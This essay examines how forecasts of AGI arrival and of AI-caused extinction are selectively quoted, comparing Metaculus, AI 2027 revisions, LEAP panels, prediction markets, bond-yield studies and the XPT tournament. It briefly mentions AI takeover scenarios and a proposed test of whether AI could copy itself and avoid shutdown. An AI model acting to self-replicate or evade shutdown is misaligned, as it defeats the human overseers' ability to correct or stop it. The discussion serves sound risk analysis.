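On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, the White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". The full text, which a blogger reproduced in *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), contains no crowd forecast and no date for AGI. Sacks says the "Doomers" predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a superintelligence. He disputes this by citing recent model releases, saying that the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different strengths. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* led with the same argument about competition.

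Sacks could have found some support on Metaculus. That same day the general AI median was July 2032, about a year later than in January. The expected gap between weak AGI and superintelligence was more relevant, because his claim was about how fast AI would improve, not when AGI would arrive. On 30 October 2025 the median for that gap was 32.8 months. But the lower quartile was about nine and a half months, so the crowd still took a fast take-off seriously.

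The post is therefore not a case of selective citation in the sense used so far, but its evidence also has a problem with dates. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, summarised Sacks's argument as the claim that the predicted superintelligence "hasn't come to pass". *AI 2027*, the best-known take-off story, places the automation of AI research in 2027. Close competition in August 2025 is some evidence against an early runaway by one company, but it could not show that a prediction for 2027 was wrong. Sacks added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

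### When risk advocates cite a changed date

The small team behind *AI 2027* calls for AI development to slow down and publishes its own forecasts. These are not crowd forecasts, but people quote changes in them in the same way. In December 2025 the team released a revised model with later dates. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"), by the Japanese technology editor 一色, reported a delay of about four years. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum described a much shorter delay: "AI 2027, which was actually AI 2028, is now AI 2029".

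Much of the difference comes from the starting point. According to Wiblin, when the writers published their story, they already expected a superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than the story has it. Measuring from the story's date adds that year and a half to the delay. The end point also varies. The Japanese article used the revised model's central estimate of May 2031 for an automated programmer, while the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, was late 2029.

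The team's forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated programmer forward to mid-2028 and listed the reasons. The team relied mostly on measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete. They now estimated that this length was doubling about every four months, down from their previous estimate of five and a half. Readers can look up those measurements, which could also have pushed the date later.

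In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected that in 2027 an AI company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They therefore called it "incredibly urgent" to pause development or slow it substantially. The biggest reason for their forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November.

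A forecast that changes this much on one new estimate could change back if the estimate does. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues said they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors. To their credit, they had also published later dates in December 2025, even though those dates weakened the case for urgency. The title is less carefully worded. It says the "intelligence explosion" will happen in 2027 "after all", which suggests a return to the original forecast, but 2027 was the date in the story and was earlier than the writers had expected.

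### Telling evidence from noise

New forecasters usually do not move the median of a large crowd by much. Between the copies from December 2024 and February 2025, the number of people who had answered the general AI question rose from 1,437 to 1,499. If all 62 newcomers had chosen very early dates and every forecast had counted equally, the new median would have been at about the old 48th percentile, perhaps half a year earlier. The median actually moved 21 months. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the newcomers had more influence than this calculation assumes, but most of the change probably came from earlier forecasters who revised their forecasts.

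Changes in wording are a bigger problem over long periods. Forecasters who joined the weak AGI question after "weakly general" appeared in its title may have had an easier target in mind. Some of the fall in the forecast date from 2050 could reflect this easier target rather than faster progress.

News is harder to sort, because a reaction to it may be justified. FutureSearch argues from probability theory that a careful forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects next month's news to bring her date forward, she should bring it forward now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly. But this principle applies to probabilities, not directly to median dates. The forecaster who always gives a 29 per cent chance for the next year can predict that her median will be a year later next year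 if weak AGI has not arrived by then. She is still consistent, because there is also a 29 per cent chance that it does arrive and shows her date was too late.

By these standards, the change between July and October 2026 is the best evidence in the series that forecasters had changed their minds. In those three months, the general AI median moved almost two years earlier, roughly three times as far as in the brief swing that spring, and the weak AGI median moved nearly a year earlier. The passage of time pushes forecast dates later, so it cannot explain these shifts. Others, including Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had reached similar conclusions about the pace of AI.

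Even so, "Forecasters expect weak AGI in ten months" would have been risky to write in October 2026. The lower quartile on that day's page was 23 September 2026, about a month earlier, so the crowd was placing a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought an existing system already met the conditions, and others had probably not looked at their forecasts for a while. A speaker who believes no such system exists yet should exclude that quarter, which moves the median to somewhere between September 2027 and November 2029.

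## Choosing the platform: AGI dates from panels, betting markets and bond prices

In 2026 a speaker could cite a respectable source for a median AGI date of 2030, 2047 or 2050. Betting markets offered probabilities instead of dates, and one price for AGI before 2030 was as high as 71 per cent.

The table below compares the main figures. The LEAP figures come from the panel's eighth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers, and 80,000 Hours reports their answers. The Kalshi prices come from copies on the website of Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, titled *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?* The Polymarket figure is from TechBullion.

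| Source | Date | What has to happen | Who answered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak AGI question | October 2026 | One system passes four tests, including school mathematics and a video game | About 1,800 users | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI question | October 2026 | One system passes four harder tests, including assembly of a model car | About 1,900 users | Median November 2030 |
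| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Panel of over 300 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Panel of 60 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | AI can do every task better than people | 2,778 researchers | Median 2047 |
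| Kalshi, OpenAI contract | April 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Traders | 44% before 2030 |
| Kalshi, any-company contract | June 2026 | Any company announces that it has achieved AGI | Traders | 71% before 2030 |
| Polymarket | Early 2026 | "AGI", with no further terms in TechBullion's report | Traders | 9% by 2027 |

### The condition behind LEAP's 2050

LEAP defines AGI by performance in jobs, whereas Metaculus uses a set of tests. Under LEAP's definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same FRI post gives another definition, a commercial system that beats the top human performance on "the vast majority"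 of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher standard for each task but covers fewer tasks.

FRI asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave 80 per cent and 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. Likewise, the overall chance is 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. Most people take a median date to mean an even chance, which comes in about 2057 if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, so their median year of 2047 means a 40 per cent chance by then.

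This multiplication is exact for one forecaster but rough for a panel, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. It is still a better reading than treating 2050 as the even-chance date. That mistake is easy to make because FRI's own heading for the result gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and leaves out the condition.

In June 2026, soon after the survey, the Metaculus median for general AI was February 2033. The two groups' dates for a 50 per cent chance were then about 24 years apart. Differences in definition must explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, 33 superforecasters answered a question that used Metaculus's conditions. According to 80,000 Hours, their median forecast gave AGI a 25 per cent chance by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT came out and would probably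 have given earlier dates if asked a year later, but that seems unlikely to have closed the gap with Metaculus.

The panel gives a late date for AGI but still expects AI to be important before then. In the same survey the experts gave, on average, a 70 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity, up from 63 per cent in 2025. The superforecasters gave 65.5 per cent. A critic quoting 2050 and an accelerationist quoting the 70 per cent can therefore cite the same panel.

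### Contracts that pay on an announcement

Kalshi's traders are betting on what companies will say. The OpenAI contract pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI, and the only source for settling it is OpenAI. If Google built AGI first, the contract would pay nothing unless OpenAI also announced that it had attained AGI. That is a large omission, since The Information, a technology news site, found that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two markets on Manifold, the play-money site, on who will develop AGI first.

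The any-company contract covers all public companies and any private company that at least two of the listed business news sources have reported on. The company must state outright that it has achieved AGI, and "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" do not count. The claim does not have to be true, so a small company seeking publicity could settle the contract. This may be one reason why its price was 27 points above that of the OpenAI contract. The two prices were taken two months apart, so news could also explain some of the difference.

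When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that future observers might see it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the launch materials made no such claim. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that act largely on their own and do most paid work better than people can. Brockman's remark does not seem to meet Kalshi's terms, because he was describing what people might say later. A slightly bolder statement from the company about the same model might have met them.

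The people who know most about a coming announcement work at the companies. Kalshi bars anyone with material non-public information from trading on the any-company contract, and The Information reports that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. These rules protect other traders, but they also mean that the price should not reflect what insiders know unless some of them break the rules.

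Manifold's play-money markets also give differing forecasts for AGI. The Information described Manifold as giving even odds on whether AGI would come before or after 2036. In Ånestrand's survey of February 2025, another Manifold market had put the chance of AGI before 2029 at 57 per cent. A speaker could attribute either forecast to "Manifold traders".

The figures are easier to compare with a common deadline, such as the start of 2030. Traders gave a 71 per cent chance that at least one company would announce AGI by then, and a 44 per cent chance that OpenAI would. The quartiles on Metaculus imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent that general AI will arrive by that date, and the LEAP experts' answers imply well under 20 per cent.

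### Who quotes which source

In an April 2025 forum post, one critic wrote that most AI experts and superforecasters, when surveyed about AGI, give dates "closer to 50 or 100 years than 5 or 10 years". A forecast fits that description if it is later than 2055, because 30 years is halfway between 10 and 50.

The critic had good evidence about superforecasters. In the XPT, they gave a 20.5 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 74.8 per cent chance that he would by 2100, which puts the 50 per cent mark somewhere in the 2070s. The tournament's experts, of whom no more than 15 answered, gave 45.5 per cent by 2050 and 85 per cent by 2100, which puts their 50 per cent mark in the mid-2050s, near the border.

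For AI researchers, the claim depends on which answer from the 2023 survey is used. Their median date for AI that can do every task better than people was 2047, only 22 years away. But they gave a 20 per cent chance that it would be possible to automate all occupations by 2079, which would more than support the critic. 80,000 Hours finds this gap hard to explain, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. It suggests that some respondents imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even if machines could do them better, or that they had not thought carefully. Either way, the choice of which answer to report as the view of "AI researchers" shifts the date by decades.

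The LEAP figures came later and are less useful to the critic. In 2026, the experts' conditional date of 2050 was 24 years away, within the 30-year cutoff, while the even-chance date of about 2057 was 31 years away, just past it.

Journalists have used LEAP in the same way against the companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted the panel's report with a claim by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that superintelligence is "in sight". The article treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing, a system that could outperform human intelligence on all fronts, but LEAP's own AGI question uses a much less demanding definition.

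80,000 Hours, on the risk advocates' side, leans the other way, though far more openly. Its table of expert views lists the year by which each group gives AGI a 25 per cent chance: 2026 for the heads of AI companies, 2027 for Metaculus and about 2032 for researchers. Had it listed medians, the researchers' year would have been 2047. The Metaculus entry dates from January 2025, although the article's text gives a newer figure of 2029. Both choices make AGI look closer. But the table clearly labels the 25 per cent, dates its entries and lists weaknesses of every group, including the company heads' incentive to hype their work. The article concludes only that AGI before 2030 is "a realistic possibility", and it gives readers enough information to disagree.

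TechBullion's article is a worse guide because it merges the sources. It calls the Metaculus median an "expert estimate", although anyone can join Metaculus, and adds that prediction markets "tell a similar story". The markets it cites gave a 40 per cent chance of OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030 and a 9 per cent chance of AGI by 2027. The article also gives the median date in the 2023 survey as 2040, seven years earlier than 80,000 Hours does.

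### What interest rates would show

Some writers prefer a market in which far more money is at stake and nobody is asked about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, credit the argument to a working paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now. People who think that they may not be alive have less reason too. In both cases borrowers have to offer savers more, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) goes up. In its simplest form:

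real interest rate = impatience + constant × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it next year. The constant measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and Andrews and Farboodi set it at 2. If impatience is 1 per cent a year and people expect growth of 1.5 per cent, the real rate is 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 per cent. If everyone became certain that AI would raise growth to 10 per cent, the rate would be 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 per cent.

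Investors who give the boom only a one-in-five chance will price a bond by averaging its value in the two futures, not by averaging the two rates. A bond that pays 100 dollars in ten years, in today's money, is worth about 68 dollars at 4 per cent and 15 dollars at 21 per cent. Weighting these values four to one gives 57 dollars, which corresponds to a rate of 5.8 per cent. If investors instead see a one-in-five chance of extinction within the ten years, and ordinary growth otherwise, the bond is worth four fifths of 68 dollars, or 54, and the rate is 6.3 per cent. A high rate could therefore reflect an expected boom or a fear of extinction, and the rate alone would not show which.

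Sceptics have taken low interest rates as evidence that investors expect neither a good nor a bad transformation from AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues in an appendix that rates would be high if either were on the horizon, and that investors evidently give it a low probability. The critic who wrote about 50 or 100 years made the point more briefly, writing that "the stock market doesn't think AGI is coming in 5 years".

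The other possible conclusion is that investors are wrong. Anyone who believes this could borrow for the long term at today's rates, or bet that bond prices will fall, and profit when other investors come to agree. The economist Tyler Cowen has put a similar challenge to people who predict doom. They can reply that nobody collects winnings after an extinction, but rates would rise as soon as other investors began to share the fear, so the bet would pay while there was still time to spend the money. The reply is stronger if extinction comes with little warning.

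Low rates are fair evidence that investors do not put a high probability on explosive growth within ten years, but poor evidence about a small chance of it or about AGI in the 2040s. If the chance of the boom in the example is 2 per cent rather than 20, the rate rises by only 0.16 points, and ordinary economic news could easily obscure a change that small.

There are also reasons to doubt the formula. Greater uncertainty about the future makes people save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. The prospect of a disaster that leaves survivors also lowers them, because a safe bond is most valuable to people who have lost nearly everything else. Someone who fears that AI will impoverish people without killing them could therefore expect rates to fall. The historical record is also mixed. Andrews and Farboodi report that Chow and colleagues found higher growth alongside higher medium-term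 real rates across countries, while earlier studies, many using shorter-term rates, found a modest or negative relationship.

Other market figures can suggest a different answer. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that large technology firms' spending on AI, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expectations of economic growth, with great uncertainty. Share prices are harder to interpret than bond prices because they depend on a firm's future profits as well as on interest rates. As one forum user pointed out, AI that made office workers much more productive could justify high share prices without being AGI.

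### Bond yields around model releases

To see how investors react to AI news, Andrews and Farboodi measured the yields on American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. A yield is the yearly return to someone who buys the bond at its current price. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. On the simple argument, news of faster progress should have raised them.

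To check whether the changes were due to chance, the two economists compared them with changes around thousands of sets of random dates. They estimated that, if releases had no effect, there would be about a 4 per cent probability of a change this large in a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. A test that does not assume random release dates gave 8 per cent. With 30 days on each side, the figures were 13 and 15 per cent, which most economists would not call significant. The pattern is reasonably well supported over a few weeks, but the evidence is weaker over longer periods.

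In the simple model, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings. The growth figure is hard to believe as it stands, because thirty such releases would lower expected growth by about 1.5 points, all the growth in the example above.

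Several economists have proposed reasons why yields could fall even when investors expect more growth. Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and makes its debt safer, so investors accept a lower return. Another explanation is that the gains go to wealthy households, which save much of the money and so push up the price of safe bonds. AI might also enrich shareholders while leaving the buyers of safe bonds worse off.

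Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around the release of closed models, which stay under the developer's control, but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This may be because investors care who receives the gains, although open and closed releases may also differ in other ways.

Readers of the bond study have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, answered its title question with "No" and reproduced the abstract of that year's version. The July 2026 version, which covers more releases, concludes that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously. The two answers conflict less than they seem to. If yields move on AI news, investors presumably think AI matters for the whole economy, but in the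 simple model the direction of the movement means lower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Neither answer gives a date or even a probability for AGI, because the study measures changes in beliefs, not their level, and a change of 0.1 points could start from almost any view of AI.

The study also depends partly on Metaculus. Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good news about the pace of AI if the Metaculus median date for general AI moved earlier around it, and as bad news if the date moved later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 good-news releases and did not rise around the 13 others. A speaker who cites this result as the market's independent confirmation of the Metaculus forecast overlooks that the forecast was used to sort the releases. The sorting is also fragile, since the median can swing by months within weeks and tends to drift later when nothing happens.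 Andrews and Farboodi found that the sorting changed with the question, too. On measures such as the chance of human-level AI before 2040, even the releases they had classed as bad news looked like good news on average.

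## Choosing the crowd: estimates of AI catastrophe that differ tenfold

In 2022 FRI asked superforecasters and AI experts the same question about AI, in the same months and under the same rules. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. Because only the forecasters differed, a speaker who quotes one of these figures is choosing between crowds.

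The figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Her table has answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two counts are probably swapped. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 of them answered as AI experts.

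Participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and written explanations in teams. FRI gave prizes for good explanations. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for forecasts about years after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and scored well if they came close.

| Event | Crowd | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
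|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' extinction figure is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. A speaker can also make the two groups seem to agree by comparing their answers to different questions. For example, the claim that "superforecasters and experts both put the danger at 2 or 3 per cent" combines the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe with the experts' figure for extinction.

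Members of each crowd also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

### Four months without agreement

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, describes the hope that experts' knowledge, superforecasters' skill at prediction, and prizes for accuracy would lead the two groups to converge. They mostly did not, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

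Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they couldn't be proved wrong for decades. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks the danger starts when AI surpasses people would forecast the same way. That belief doesn't explain as easily why they misjudged other people's views.

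Participants who commented under FRI's announcement gave more ordinary explanations. One said he had waited more than a week for team-mates to reply and had forgotten the subject by the time they did. His team had a dozen members, most of them using anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comments could settle such complex questions and had wanted to set up calls.

According to another comment there, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, including extinction by AI. Nobody in the discussion had tested this. Even so, a small group of volunteers, many with ties to a community that worries about such risks, is a poor basis for claims about what AI experts believe.

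Critics can cite an even lower number by selecting forecasters on their reciprocal scores. The median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth by this score, and 0.24 per cent among the five AI experts in the top fifth of their own group. However, superforecasters did better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar points out that they are a small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so their scores may reflect how well they know each other's views more than how well they predict events.

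### What the 0.38 per cent takes for granted

A forecast of extinction by AI combines the chance that very capable AI arrives with the chance that it then kills everyone. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2 to 6 per cent among the experts. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters gave 3 per cent and the experts 7 per cent, so the experts' estimate was only a little more than twice as high.

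The superforecasters of 2022 thought AGI was probably about half a century away. A speaker who expects AGI around 2030 but cites their 0.38 per cent for extinction is relying on people who expected AGI much later. The superforecasters' 1 per cent is closer to what the speaker needs, although it too comes from 2022.

The low figure also assumes some precautions. Teams that gave low estimates expected, among other things, that governments would regulate AI successfully, that safety research would keep growing and that people would defend themselves. An accelerationist who cites 0.38 per cent as a reason not to regulate AI is arguing against one of the things that kept the number low. The forecasts do not show how much higher the number would be without regulation.

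The superforecasters still considered the risk important. FRI asked both crowds how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity, and both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only in the survey after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion among the threats in a world that was spending nothing on them yet. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction by AI was about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear war.

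### Who quotes which crowd

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the critics Narayanan and Kapoor quoted both XPT medians, with the quartiles, to show how far forecasters disagree. This was fairer than quoting only the lower median, which would have suited their argument. But they were wrong to write that all the estimates came from people with "deep expertise on the topic", because the superforecasters were generalists.

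People who warn about AI risk can cite AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, whose samples were far larger than the XPT's. In 2022, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run outcome of human-level AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A speaker who says "Half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of extinction" is using the top of that range and leaving out the other outcomes the questions covered. The researchers also filled in a questionnaire, whereas XPT participants had months to think and a reward for doing so.

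Critics can also cite surveys that suit them. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports a survey in which researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI professionals what one thing worried them most about AI. Three per cent named existential risk. The blog's subheading correctly says that almost nobody ranked it as their top concern, but the headline implies that almost nobody worries about it. Someone can think extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about existing misuse. This 3 per cent is a share of people and is unrelated to the XPT experts' 3 per cent, although a careless writer could cite the two as the same finding.

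Survey questions that ask people to name threats in their own words measure what comes to mind first, as Rethink Priorities (2024) points out. It cites a survey in which about 7 per cent of American and 11 per cent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. A survey that instead gives people a list of threats including AI will remind them of it.

Risk advocates can also cite the public as their crowd. 80,000 Hours based the title of *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) on an American poll, but noted in the article that respondents were also worried about asteroids, infertility and alien invasion, which it considered very unlikely causes of extinction. Anyone who reads the whole article can therefore see a reason not to rely on the poll.

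The highest estimate came from the least representative crowd. In March 2026, 89 people at Harvard answered the same questions before and after an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median estimate afterwards was 70 per cent. They had chosen to attend and had just heard one of the book's authors make his case. The question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. It asked what would result from "unimpeded AI development", whereas the XPT question allowed for people slowing AI down or making it safer.

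### Samotsvety's 25 per cent and Metaculus's 2

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong records. In 2022 it gave a 25 per cent chance that AI with goals at odds with ours would take over by 2100, if no other catastrophe came first. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how this could be ten times the Metaculus figure of 2 to 2.5 per cent.

The two crowds' estimates differ partly because they were forecasting different events. Samotsvety forecast an AI takeover, which could leave most people alive, whereas the Metaculus questions count deaths. Hadshar gives the Metaculus forecasts for 2100 as 3.99 per cent for an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity and 1.9 per cent for extinction. The difference in definition probably does not explain the whole gap. One reader of a later FRI study thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes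 from AI in general. Applying that ratio to Samotsvety's takeover forecast would give a 5 per cent chance of extinction, still more than twice the Metaculus figure.

Samotsvety's post gave Metaculus little weight for two reasons. First, Metaculus's scoring rewarded people for quick forecasts on many questions, and the post included a guess that fewer than 20 per cent of those forecasting AI there had done work equivalent to reading one long report on the risk. Second, anyone could join Metaculus, whereas Samotsvety selected its members for their track records. The post also advised readers to treat Samotsvety's own numbers as "a few data points among many".

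His argument about effort is reasonable, though the 20 per cent is a guess, and people who choose to read a long report on AI risk may already be more worried than others. The case for selection is weaker than it looks, because favouring strong forecasters had helped only a little on resolved questions. At the time, Metaculus also published a version of its forecast that gave better forecasters more weight. On yes-or-no questions, this version scored 0.438 at resolution, against 0.426 for the ordinary forecast (higher is better).

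### Twenty points apart by 2100, ten points apart over a thousand years

FRI followed the XPT with a smaller project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31.

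Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than a trillion dollars a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

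When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, the sceptics put the risk at 30 per cent and the concerned group put it at 40. The wider set included extinction, the death of half of humanity, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed mainly about what would follow and how soon. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

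The statement "Even sceptics see a 30 per cent chance that AI will do humanity severe harm" is therefore accurate, but it would mislead most listeners, who would think of their own lifetimes. "Superforecasters put the risk at 0.12 per cent" is also a poor summary of the project, because the researchers had picked these people for their low estimates. The 30 and 40 per cent estimates do not show agreement about extinction, since they answer a question with a different deadline and a different set of harms.

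The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would narrow the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the typical gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of danger, while the concerned group gave more weight to theory, so no single short-term question would resolve most of their disagreement.

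### From 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million

Changing the form of the answer can affect an estimate more than changing the crowd. FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates for its XPT report. Their median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent from all causes and 2 per cent from AI. In a follow-up survey, FRI asked people from the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for all causes and 1 in 30 million for AI, or 750,000 and 600,000 times lower respectively.

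Besides changing the form of the answer, FRI's follow-up listed ten examples, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a newborn baby becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents may have chosen a huge number because they had just read several. To separate the two effects, forum users suggested giving one group the tiny examples as percentages and another group common events, such as two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday, as odds. Either way, most respondents probably had no settled probability in mind, so a speaker should not quote the public's 2 per cent as support for the experts' 3.

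How far this applies to the experts and superforecasters is uncertain. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on them, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. One forum user replied that a smaller effect could still be a thousandfold. The superforecasters gave 0.0001 per cent for extinction by 2030, so they were able to give very low answers in percentages, though the format may still have influenced their 2100 forecast.

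Critics have quoted this result loosely too. In November 2025, one forum critic cited the 750,000-fold change while objecting to a question FRI had asked its expert panel. The critic gave the figures correctly but called the participants only "respondents", so readers could not tell that they were members of the public. Another forum writer compared the 5 per cent estimate for all causes with the 1 in 30 million estimate for AI alone.

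### Whether governments should use any of these figures

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping a company from releasing a model openly, owes them an explanation, and a probability alone is not one. Forecasters could base the probability on past cases, as insurers do for car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. They could calculate it from a theory, as scientists partly can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for technical progress and politics. Otherwise, they can only ask people to trust their judgement because of their record.

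Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's record is not enough. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does too, except that it never goes below 1 per cent. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster was better. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

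That conclusion is too strong, because a tester could use only rare events. If a forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events and she is right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A few hundred such questions would therefore be enough to cast doubt on her if none of the events happened. The objection still holds for AI extinction, since there are not 300 similar cases to test her on.

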